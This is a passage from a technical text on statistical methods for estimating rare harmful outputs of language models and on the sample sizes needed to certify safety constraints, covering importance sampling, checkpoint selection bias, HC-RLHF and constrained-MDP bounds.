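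Treating all nk responses as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the prompt averages, and adjusting it when prompts are related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error for Anthropic models was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the adjustment. In a safety test, paraphrases of one request are related in the same way as questions about one passage. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such analyses, cites this threefold difference as an effect of repeatedly sampling the same item. Miller measured it on different questions that shared a passage, so the effect of repeated sampling could be larger or smaller.

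### Estimating rare harms with fewer samples

The inverse-square law applies when a tester learns about a model only by scoring its own rollouts. A tester with access to the model's weights can also compute the probability of any response, and several methods published in 2026 use these probabilities to estimate the rate of rare harms from fewer samples.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a small test misses. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

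Their alternative is importance sampling. They add a vector to the internal activations of the model π to make it less likely to refuse, which gives an unsafe version q. They sample responses from q and weight each response's cost by π(y | x)/q(y | x), the same correction that makes old rollouts usable after an update. In their tests, the weighted average matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 responses from q were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses sampled directly from π, the chance of seeing even one harmful response would be only about 1 in 20.

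The saving depends on q failing in the same ways as π. Suppose π gives harmful answers of one kind with probability 0.01% and of another kind with probability 0.09%, and q almost never produces the second kind. Most tests will then return a stable estimate near 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. When a response of the second kind does appear, its weight is very large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The usual confidence bounds don't detect it, because the observed weights look normal. Without independent evidence that q covers the important failures, the company can't replace the 2,995 clean rollouts of a zero-failure test with a few hundred weighted ones.

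*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a separate unsafe model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. It copies texts in rare groups that look likely to turn harmful, drops some from common groups, and adjusts the weights so each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are sorted, but bad sorting increases its variance.

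Liu and colleagues tested it on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, where the toxic ending had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. With the best version, each sample was worth 2.16 direct samples. Sorting only by the toxicity of the unfinished text reduced that figure to 0.38, worse than direct sampling. Even the best version's estimates, from runs of 14,336 samples, had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. On the same task, the method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with the 2.9 that direct sampling would give. On prompts about illegal goods, with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples, that method gave an estimated harm rate of 0.57%, while 10,000 direct samples gave 0.25%. The gain of 10 to 20 times therefore doesn't hold for every task and budget.

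The largest reported gains come from Yang and colleagues, who train the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. They reward a signal related to the rare event and penalise drift from the original model, with a stronger penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. After training, each estimate on the smaller model took 128 samples. But for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates fell within an error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check a limit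 with a narrow margin.

A company without access to the weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for excessively long responses. They keep the prompts with the longest responses, search near them for prompts that produce still longer ones, and repeat. Multiplying together the shares of prompts kept in each round gives the probability of the extreme event. If they keep a tenth each time, six rounds reach one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they generate the prompts by mapping random points to the nearest tokens of another language model, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*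 (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities, for events between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It reports that an alternative based on the model's internal activations mainly overestimates rare events, which would lead a company to reject safe models rather than accept unsafe ones.

The methods of Angell, Liu, Yang and their colleagues each estimate the harm rate for one fixed prompt, and that rate can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million attempts. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question, the highest estimate was 28%. The company still needs a large sample of prompts to check an overall limit. In the earlier example, where 2% of prompts fail half the time, knowing the exact harm rate on every sampled prompt would only reduce the number of prompts needed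 from about 2,800 to 1,570.

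## Testing a model that was chosen using sampled costs

A company usually has many versions of a model and picks the one with the best measurements. Suppose training saves 100 checkpoints, all with a true harm rate of 2%, and the company scores 784 rollouts from each. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 784), or 0.5 percentage points. By the normal approximation, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard errors below the true rate, near 0.75%. The company would pick that checkpoint and believe it met the 1% limit, although its true harm rate is 2%. Under the exact binomial distribution, the lowest estimate is slightly less extreme, but there is still a 68% chance that at least one checkpoint scores below 0.9%.

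Applying the exact test from the previous section to each checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. With 784 rollouts, that test passes a model with at most three harmful responses. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 1.5% has only a 0.26% chance of passing, but if 100 such checkpoints are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. If all 100 are exactly at the limit, the chance is 99%.

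*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for any one model, the sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. But for any given sample, there may be models whose sample averages are far from their true averages, and a procedure that uses that sample to choose a model may choose one of them. Training uses a sample to choose a model at every update, because it moves the model towards whatever scored well in the latest batch.

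### A union bound over checkpoints

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the company tests K checkpoints and allows each test a failure probability of δ/K, the probability that any unsafe checkpoint passes is therefore at most δ. In the sample-size formulas, ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). For 100 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, each test needs about 2.5 times as many rollouts as a test of a single checkpoint. With a 1% limit and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, Bernstein's inequality gives about 7,000 rollouts per checkpoint (700,000 in total) instead of 2,800.

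This union bound holds even when the checkpoints resemble each other or answer the same prompts. K must count every model the company could have picked based on the test, including the ones it discarded.

The company can avoid dividing δ if it fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. It might start with the checkpoint it expects to be safest and move towards the most helpful. It then keeps the last checkpoint that passed. No checkpoint after the first unsafe one gets tested unless that one passes, so the probability that any unsafe checkpoint passes is at most δ. However, one unlucky failure early in the order ends the search.

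### Uniform convergence over a class of models

Training could have produced many models besides the saved checkpoints, and a guarantee that relies on the training rollouts alone has to hold for every model the algorithm might return. Uniform convergence provides such a guarantee. With high probability, the sample average cost is close to the true average cost for all models in a class at once.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, apply this idea to constraints. They prove that, for bounded losses, the solution of the sampled problem is within ε of the best achievable objective and exceeds each average limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples from each distribution is at least

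C · (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

C is an unspecified constant, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. Unconstrained learning needs a sample of the same order, so Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constraints don't make learning statistically harder.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) later gave a counterexample in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*. It has two candidate models, and the better one lies exactly at both of its limits. Sampling error always pushes that model over one limit or the other, so the sampled problem rejects it however large the sample is and returns the other model, which has twice the loss. This undermines the guarantee of near-optimal performance but not of safety. If every sample average is within ε of the true value, a model that meets the sampled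 limit exceeds the true limit by at most ε.

For language models, the required number of samples is far too large to collect. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that V grows roughly as W · L · log W for a network with W weights and L layers. With 7 billion weights and 32 layers, V is about 5 trillion. Language models aren't piecewise linear, so this figure only indicates the scale.

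Counting the possible weight settings directly leads to a similar conclusion. Seven billion 16-bit weights have 2^(112 billion) possible settings. A union bound over all of them raises the logarithm to about 78 billion, so testing the 1% limit takes about 72 trillion prompts. A million prompts would be enough for a model with only about 97 adjustable 16-bit weights.

Even this calculation assumes that the company can score every possible model on the same data, but each language model writes its own responses. If the company fixes both the prompts and the random numbers used in sampling, each model's responses are fully determined, so the same data can be used to score every model.

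A trained network may be simpler than its number of weights suggests. If a developer can compress it to b bits, it belongs to a class of about 2^b models, and the bound depends on b instead of W. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used compression to obtain the first informative bounds for language models, with up to slightly over 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended such bounds to 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. But these bounds concern text prediction, for which data is abundant. With a million prompts and the margin above, the company would have to compress everything fine-tuning changed into about 1,550 bits.

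The company could also keep the model frozen, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They sample several responses and choose the one with the highest r − λc. They tune only the multiplier λ, using a small set of prompts. In the idealised policy behind their method, expected cost never rises as λ grows. The company could therefore test 100 values of λ from largest to smallest, stop at the first failure, and use the full δ for each test.

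Limits that must hold on every prompt are harder to learn than limits on an average. Boero and colleagues show that uniform convergence alone doesn't give a sample size that works for every distribution of prompts, because a group of prompts may be too rare to appear in the sample and still greatly affect the best achievable model. Boero and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier on each training example, which amounts to loosening the constraint on a few examples.

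### Fresh samples and Seldonian algorithms

A remedy that needs far fewer rollouts is to test the chosen model on new ones that weren't used to choose it. The new prompts are independent of the choice, so the rollout counts for a fixed model apply again, however many weights or checkpoints were tried. In the opening example, the company could choose a checkpoint using its 784 rollouts and then draw 2,800 new ones. It would expect about 56 harmful responses, and the checkpoint would pass only with 14 or fewer.

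The company has to set aside prompts for this test and accept that it may end up with no model that passes. It can reduce that risk by testing several finalists. If it tests five and uses a union bound, it needs about 1.5 times as many rollouts for each.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made a guarantee of this kind part of the definition of a learning algorithm. They require an algorithm a, which receives random data D, to satisfy

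Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is positive for unacceptable models. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines g and δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure the guarantee holds. This spares the user from having to find a penalty that happens to produce safe behaviour.

Thomas and colleagues simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, their Seldonian algorithm never changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm kept the initial treatment when there was too little evidence that a change was safe, and needed three to six months of data to find a safe change.

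### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu and colleagues applied this framework to language models in 2025 with High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). They first split the prompts into a training set and a safety set, and reserved the safety set for the final test.

They then train the model on the training set with a Lagrangian method, using a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K · s ≤ d, with K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n.

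Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, B is the batch size and n is the number of safety prompts. The factors t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution and depend on δ. The term with B accounts for noisy batches and for the repeated use of the training prompts. The term with n accounts in advance for the final test. Chittepu and colleagues chose the coefficients 4 and 2 by experiment.

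With B = 32, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.97, so the average cost during training has to be almost a full standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a gap of only 0.02 standard deviations, so most of the method's safety margin comes from the training constraint.

Including the standard deviation has a side effect. Apart from a constant, the training penalty on a response with cost c is

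λ · [c + K(c − m)² / (2s)],

where m is the average cost. This penalty is smallest at c = m − s/K, about one standard deviation below the average when K is 0.97. Beyond that point, a less harmful response receives a larger penalty because it increases the spread of the costs.

For the final test, the trained model responds to each safety prompt and the cost model scores the responses. The algorithm returns the trained model only if the Student t upper bound on its expected cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model. The proof treats this outcome as safe, but actual safety depends on which model the developer then deploys.

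The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the upper bound falls below the model's true expected cost, and a valid bound falls below that cost with probability at most δ. Training never uses the safety set, so it doesn't affect this argument.

The guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model, on prompts from the same distribution as the safety set. It does not cover severe responses whose scores are offset by harmless ones in the average, or later changes in how users phrase requests. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a cost limit of 0 may not correspond to the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

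The theorem also depends on the t bound, which can fail when harms are rare. Chittepu and colleagues don't give a sample size at which the bound becomes reliable for a learned cost. Hoeffding's inequality would be safer but looser. Suppose the costs were known to range from −20 to 20 and had a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 rollouts and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.68 to the average cost, and the t bound would add 0.10.

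### How HC-RLHF performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. In the 30 repeated runs described earlier, which used Qwen2-1.5B and 1,000 training prompts each, every candidate produced by pessimistic training was safe and passed the test. Because no candidate was unsafe, these runs give almost no evidence of how well the test catches unsafe models.

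The experiments on Llama3.2-3B used 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF met all but −9 and −12. There was only one run per limit. HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint also gave it a lower target each time, so Safe RLHF might have met −9 too if its training had aimed lower.

The cost model rated between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's responses safe on all three models. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods on 100 new prompts, with these results for the larger models:

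| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The evidence is stronger for greater helpfulness than for greater harmlessness. Two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least as large as Llama's about 6% of the time, and at least as large as Qwen's about 10% of the time.

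### From the average to the whole cost distribution

In 2026, the same group replaced the limit on average cost with the dominance constraint of *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Let Q_ref(q) be the cost that a fraction q of the reference model's responses stay at or below, and let Q_π(q) be the same quantity for the trained model. Exact dominance requires Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q. Training uses a looser condition,

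∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

with κ = 10 in the experiments and quantiles estimated from sampled responses.

This condition adds up the improvements but ignores any deterioration. If costs fell by 11 across the lower 95% of the distribution and rose by 100 in the worst 5%, the integral would be 10.45 and the model would pass. The paper guarantees lower risk only if no part of the distribution gets worse. It reports that such deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

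The method can also give more weight to some parts of the distribution. On Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three seeds, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% for the new method with equal weights and 97% with all the weight on the most harmful responses. The methods were also compared on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither had trained on. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the equal-weight version won 38.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 39.8%, while a version that gives exponentially more weight to higher costs won 28.0% against it and lost 19.9%. The gain seems to come more from emphasising the worst responses than from comparing whole distributions.

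Unlike HC-RLHF, this method has no held-out test and gives no probability that the trained model meets its constraint. A company could add a test using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the estimated share of responses above every severity level at once. With about 88,000 rollouts from each model, all these estimates would be within 0.5 percentage points of the true shares, with 95% confidence for both models together. The company could then confirm dominance only at severity levels where the trained model's estimated share was lower by more than 1 percentage point, the combined error of the two estimates.

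### Retrying after a failed test

A company that gets "No Solution Found" will probably change some settings and try again. The HC-RLHF theorem covers only one attempt. Using fresh prompts keeps each test valid, but the chance that at least one candidate passes still grows with the number of attempts. If every candidate is exactly at the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%.

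If the company plans at most ten attempts, it can give each a failure probability of δ/10. If it doesn't know how many it will need, it can give attempt k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 2.5% and needs about 1.2 times as many rollouts as a single test at 5%, while the tenth gets 0.045% and needs about 2.6 times as many as that single test.

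The company can reuse the same safety prompts if it learns only whether each candidate passed. Before the first test, it could in principle list the model it will train next if the first one fails, the model it will train if that one fails too, and so on. This list doesn't depend on the safety prompts, so the union bound covers every model on it.

The argument no longer holds once engineers read the failures. If they see 30 harmful responses and train the next model to refuse those requests, the new model may do well on the old prompts and still fail on similar ones. The old safety set then underestimates the new model's harm rate by an unknown amount. Dividing δ doesn't correct that, so the company needs new prompts.

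### Deciding when to stop

A similar problem arises when the company tests one model and recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every rollout. If it is willing to keep testing indefinitely, even a model exactly at the limit will eventually pass.

The company can instead keep a running score that starts at 1. Each harmless response multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, and each harmful response multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. Each factor is the probability of that response at a harm rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore pass the model as soon as the score reaches 20, or give up at any time, without raising an unsafe model's chance of passing above that limit.

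A model with no harmful responses passes this test after 595 rollouts, about twice the 299 that the zero-failure test needs. Each harmful response adds about 139 rollouts, whereas a single one is enough to fail the zero-failure test. A model with a true rate of 0.5% eventually passes, after about 1,940 rollouts on average. The fixed-size test in the previous section needed 3,137 rollouts to give the same model a 95% chance of passing. Above a true rate of about 0.72%, the score tends to fall and the model may never pass.

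Keeping such a score for every possible limit produces a confidence sequence, which gives an upper bound on the harm rate after each rollout. With at least 95% probability, all the bounds hold simultaneously, so the company can stop whenever the bound is low enough. If it changes the model partway through, it can't keep the old score, because the earlier rollouts came from a different policy. Each new version needs its own score, starting at 1, and its own share of δ.

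## Why allowing no violation costs more samples

A test shows whether a given model meets the limit, but training has to find a model that meets it and is nearly as helpful as the limit permits. If the company only wanted safety, it could deploy a model that refuses every request and confirm its low harm rate with a few thousand rollouts. It needs more samples to get strict feasibility and near-optimal reward at the same time.

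Strict feasibility still concerns the expected cost, so individual responses may be harmful, and the theorems promise it only with high probability.

### The Slater constant

The Slater constant ζ measures how far below the limit the safest available policy lies:

ζ = d − min J(π),

where J(π) is the expected cost and the minimum runs over all available policies. If the limit is 12% and the safest available model has a harm rate of 2%, ζ is 0.1.

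When costs can't be negative, the Slater constant ζ can't exceed the limit. With a 1% limit, ζ is at most 0.01, even if the company has a model that never causes harm. Tight limits on rare harms therefore make the Slater constant small.

If ζ is zero, only the safest policies meet the limit, and an estimate with any error may rule them out. ζ is zero whenever the limit is zero and the cost is never negative. The rectified constraint in Peng and colleagues' RePO is an example, because max(C, 0) can't average less than zero. The strict bounds in this area all contain the factor 1/ζ², so they give no finite sample size for such a constraint.

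### The price of aiming below the limit

If the company can estimate expected costs to within Δ, training against a limit of d − Δ keeps the true cost at or below d. But the tighter limit may exclude the best model, so the company needs to know how much reward it could lose.

Let π* be the best policy that meets the original limit and π_s the safest policy. For each prompt, the company could use π_s with probability α = Δ/ζ and π* otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is

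(1 − α) J(π*) + α J(π_s) ≤ (1 − α) d + α (d − ζ) = d − αζ = d − Δ.

The mixture meets the tighter limit. Its expected reward is lower than that of π* by α times the difference between the two policies' expected rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this reduction is at most Δ/ζ. The best policy under the tighter limit does at least as well as the mixture, so tightening the limit by Δ lowers the best achievable expected reward by at most Δ/ζ.

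In the example with a 12% limit, tightening it by half a percentage point means using the safest model 5% of the time. The harm rate becomes 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 2% = 11.5%. If π* has an average reward of 0.8 and π_s has an average reward of 0.3, the mixture loses 0.025 in average reward relative to π*, half of what the general bound allows.

To guarantee a reward loss of at most ε, a company can therefore tighten the constraint by only Δ = εζ. It has to estimate costs to about that accuracy, which takes on the order of 1/(εζ)² samples by the inverse-square law. Under relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of ε is enough, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. With ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, these are 40,000 and 400, so allowing no violation multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ² = 100.

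For an agent, the company would choose between π_s and π* once per episode. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the total reward can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). The loss can then reach Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)), so the permitted tightening shrinks to ε(1 − γ)ζ.

The argument also works when the objective includes a KL penalty, because a mixture's penalty is never larger than the weighted average of the two policies' penalties. But the loss is then α times the gap between the two policies' full objective values, and that gap can be well above 1 if the safest policy differs greatly from the model before fine-tuning.

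The factor of 100 between the strict and relaxed guarantees assumes that the relaxed one uses the same ε for reward and cost. That makes little sense for a 1% limit, since an ε of 0.05 would permit a harm rate of 6%. Suppose the company instead accepts a reward loss of 0.05 under both guarantees, but the relaxed one lets the harm rate exceed the limit by only 0.2 percentage points. With ζ = 0.01, the strict guarantee requires an accuracy of 0.05 percentage points, which is four times finer and takes about 16 times as many samples. For a single fixed model, Bernstein's inequality gives about 15,800 rollouts at the coarser accuracy and 241,000 at the finer one.

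### Two models and a mixing rate

A better training method can't avoid needing these extra samples. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) explain why in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, using an example with only two options.

Suppose the limit on expected cost is d. A helpful model has reward 1 and expected cost d + ζ, while a cautious model has reward 0 and expected cost d − ζ. The best policy that meets the limit uses each model half the time and earns a reward of 0.5. Now let ζ be 0.1, and suppose the company's estimate of the cautious model's cost is 0.02 too high. To stay within the limit according to its estimates, the company uses the cautious model 55.6% of the time and loses 0.056 in reward.

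If the estimate is 0.02 too low, the company uses the cautious model only 45.5% of the time and exceeds the limit by 0.009. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.05 permits that excess, but strict feasibility permits none, so the company has to guard against the error by using the cautious model more often than the true costs require.

A small error of ε′ in the cost reduces the reward by about ε′/(4ζ), so the error matters more when ζ is smaller. With ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the company has to distinguish cautious models whose costs differ by about 0.02. The lower bound for testing two harm rates applies here too, so if the cautious model's harm rate is near 50%, where sampling noise is greatest, any method with δ = 0.05 needs more than 2,000 rollouts from that model alone.

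In this example, the minimum number of rollouts is proportional to σ²/(εζ)². Rare harms have a smaller variance, which offsets part of the increase, as in the test of a finished model. General theorems usually don't include this reduction, because they cover any cost between 0 and 1.

### Bounds for finite decision processes

Vaswani and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for a constrained Markov decision process with S states and A actions. They assume a simulator, also called a generative model, that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. Each query counts as one sample.

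They require a total safety score of at least b, which is equivalent to a cost limit of d = 1/(1 − γ) − b. A policy that falls short of b by ε exceeds d by ε, and ζ is the same in both versions, so their bounds apply unchanged to costs.

Under relaxed feasibility, their algorithm needs

Õ(SA · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²))

samples. This matches the known lower bound for problems without a constraint, so a constraint adds essentially nothing if small violations are acceptable. Under strict feasibility, the algorithm needs

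Õ(SA · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)).

The tightening argument explains the difference, because replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives exactly the strict bound. The strict bound is therefore larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where (1 − γ)ζ is the Slater constant as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, totals range from 0 to 10. If ε is 5% of that range and ζ is 10%, the relaxed bound gives 4 million samples and the strict bound gives 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

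The algorithm queries every state–action pair equally often and estimates a model of the process from the results. For a relaxed guarantee, it loosens the limit by 3ε/8 so that estimation error doesn't exclude the best policy. This is why the relaxed bound doesn't contain ζ. For a strict guarantee, it tightens the limit by a small constant times ε(1 − γ)ζ. In both cases, it then repeatedly finds the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost, adjusting the multiplier λ after each round, and returns an equal mixture of the policies it found.

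These policies depend on the same samples that the algorithm uses to evaluate them, and the same problem makes a chosen checkpoint look too safe. Vaswani and colleagues deal with this by rounding λ to a finite grid and adding small random amounts to the rewards, so that every state has a clear best action. The algorithm then has few enough possible policies that a union bound over them adds only logarithmic factors.

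Their lower bound extends the two-model example to a full decision process. A branching path leads to one of S + 1 places. In each place, a policy can enter a loop that earns reward at every step but has a total cost above the limit, or a resting state that earns nothing and has a cost ζ below the limit. The best policy has to combine the two. In each of SA variants of the problem, one action in one loop has a slightly higher chance of continuing the loop. This brings the loop's total cost closer to the limit, so a policy can use that loop more often.

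The change barely affects the reward earned inside the loop, and a learner without a constraint could ignore it. Under strict feasibility, a difference in cost of order ε(1 − γ)ζ changes the best achievable reward by order ε. The learner has to check all SA actions for this small difference, and the total number of samples needed matches the strict upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound applies to the hardest problems of a given size. If the most helpful policy's cost is well below the limit, the learner doesn't need to estimate it precisely, and the factor 1/ζ² may not matter.

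### Episodes, several limits and long-run averages

A simulator lets the learner start from any state. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study a learner without this advantage, which plays complete episodes of H steps from the same starting state and can reach other states only through its own actions. They state the constraint directly as a cost below a limit. Their algorithm needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes under relaxed feasibility and Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)) under strict feasibility.

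The tightening is Δ = ζε/(2H), which follows from the mixture argument with total rewards of up to H. To explore, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their cost, so they look more rewarding and safer than the data alone would suggest. Liu and colleagues base their lower bound on the result for simulators. A simulator can reproduce any episode, so a learner restricted to episodes can't do better than one with a simulator.

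Their strict guarantee covers only the average cost of the returned policy, which randomly picks one of the policies used during training. Some of those policies may have been well above the limit, so the guarantee does not make training safe.

Companies often have more than one constraint. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the simulator results to m constraints. Their bound grows by a factor of m under relaxed feasibility and m³ under strict feasibility, so five constraints would multiply the strict bound by 125. They doubt that the m³ factor is necessary, because an earlier strict bound grows only in proportion to m, although it depends more heavily on the horizon.

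With several limits, ζ is the largest margin by which a single policy can stay below all of them at once. Suppose the company limits harmful responses to 1% and refusals of harmless requests to 5%. A model that refuses everything has a large margin on harm but breaks the other limit. If the best compromise has a harm rate of 0.6% and refuses 4.8% of harmless requests, ζ is only 0.2 percentage points. Conflicting limits can therefore raise the number of samples by far more than the factor m³ alone.

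Some agents run indefinitely, and the company may care about their average reward and cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies this case with a simulator. Its method needs Õ(SA(B + M)/ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility and Õ(SA(B + M)/(ε²ζ²)) for strict feasibility. Here B is an upper bound on the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and M is an upper bound on how much the starting state can add to a policy's accumulated reward or cost. The paper's matching lower bound applies to algorithms that sample every state–action pair equally often.

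These results assume that the learner knows bounds on B and M and a positive lower bound on ζ, and they require a condition on how much future rewards and costs vary. The returned policy is again a mixture, but here the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If half the draws give a harm rate of 1.8% and half give 0.2%, the mixture averages 1% and meets a 1% limit. A company that runs a single agent may still be left with the 1.8% policy permanently.

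The table compares the upper bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. The second row counts episodes and the others count simulator queries.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Strict divided by relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² |
| Complete episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | (H/ζ)² |
| Discounted, with m limits | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | (m/((1 − γ)ζ))² |
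| Long-run average | SA(B + M)/ε² | SA(B + M)/(ε²ζ²) | 1/ζ² |

### Finding out ζ

The strict algorithms use ζ to decide how far to tighten the limit. If the value is too large, they tighten the limit so much that the policy loses more reward than the company accepted, or even that no policy can meet it. Buckley and colleagues note that any positive lower bound on ζ will do. A value that is too small is safe but requires more samples, and half the true value requires four times as many.

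Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ when the company doesn't know it. Their procedure ignores the reward and searches for the safest policy. It starts with a rough estimate of that policy's distance from the limit, then repeatedly halves the allowed error until the measured distance is at least nine times the error. With high probability, the result is within 20% of the true ζ. The procedure takes Õ(SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²)) samples, which is usually a small part of the total because it doesn't depend on ε.

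For a language model with a single limit on harm, the company can get a lower bound on ζ more simply by running the zero-failure test on a model that refuses everything. If 2,995 clean rollouts put that model's harm rate below 0.1%, ζ is at least 0.009 under a 1% limit. With a second limit on unnecessary refusals, this no longer works, and the company has to search for a good compromise. Buckley and colleagues say that ζ is hard to estimate in practice and leave that problem to future work.

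Δ/ζ may also be much larger than the reward the company would lose. The mixture argument works with any policy below the limit, and the safest one is often a poor choice. Suppose the best model at the 1% limit has a reward of 0.8. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful responses and has a reward of 0.1, while a cautious model has a harm rate of 0.4% and a reward of 0.75. To meet a lower limit of 0.8%, the company could use the refusing model for 20% of prompts and lose 0.14 in reward. It could instead use the cautious model for a third of prompts and lose only 0.017.

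The general bound for this tightening is 0.2, about twelve times the second figure. When a slightly less helpful model is much safer, the company can set a wide margin and needs fewer rollouts. The factor 1/ζ² applies when the company knows nothing about how helpfulness changes near the limit.

### What carries over to language models

The factor SA makes these bounds too large to use as literal sample sizes for a language model. If an action is a complete response, A is astronomically large. If an action is a single token, A is only the vocabulary size, but S must include every possible unfinished response.

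SA appears because the tabular algorithms learn about every state–action pair separately, so evidence that one request for malware is dangerous doesn't help them assess a reworded version. A language model that has learned to refuse the first request will often also refuse the second, so it may need far fewer samples than SA suggests, but the theorems for tables don't provide an estimate of how many.

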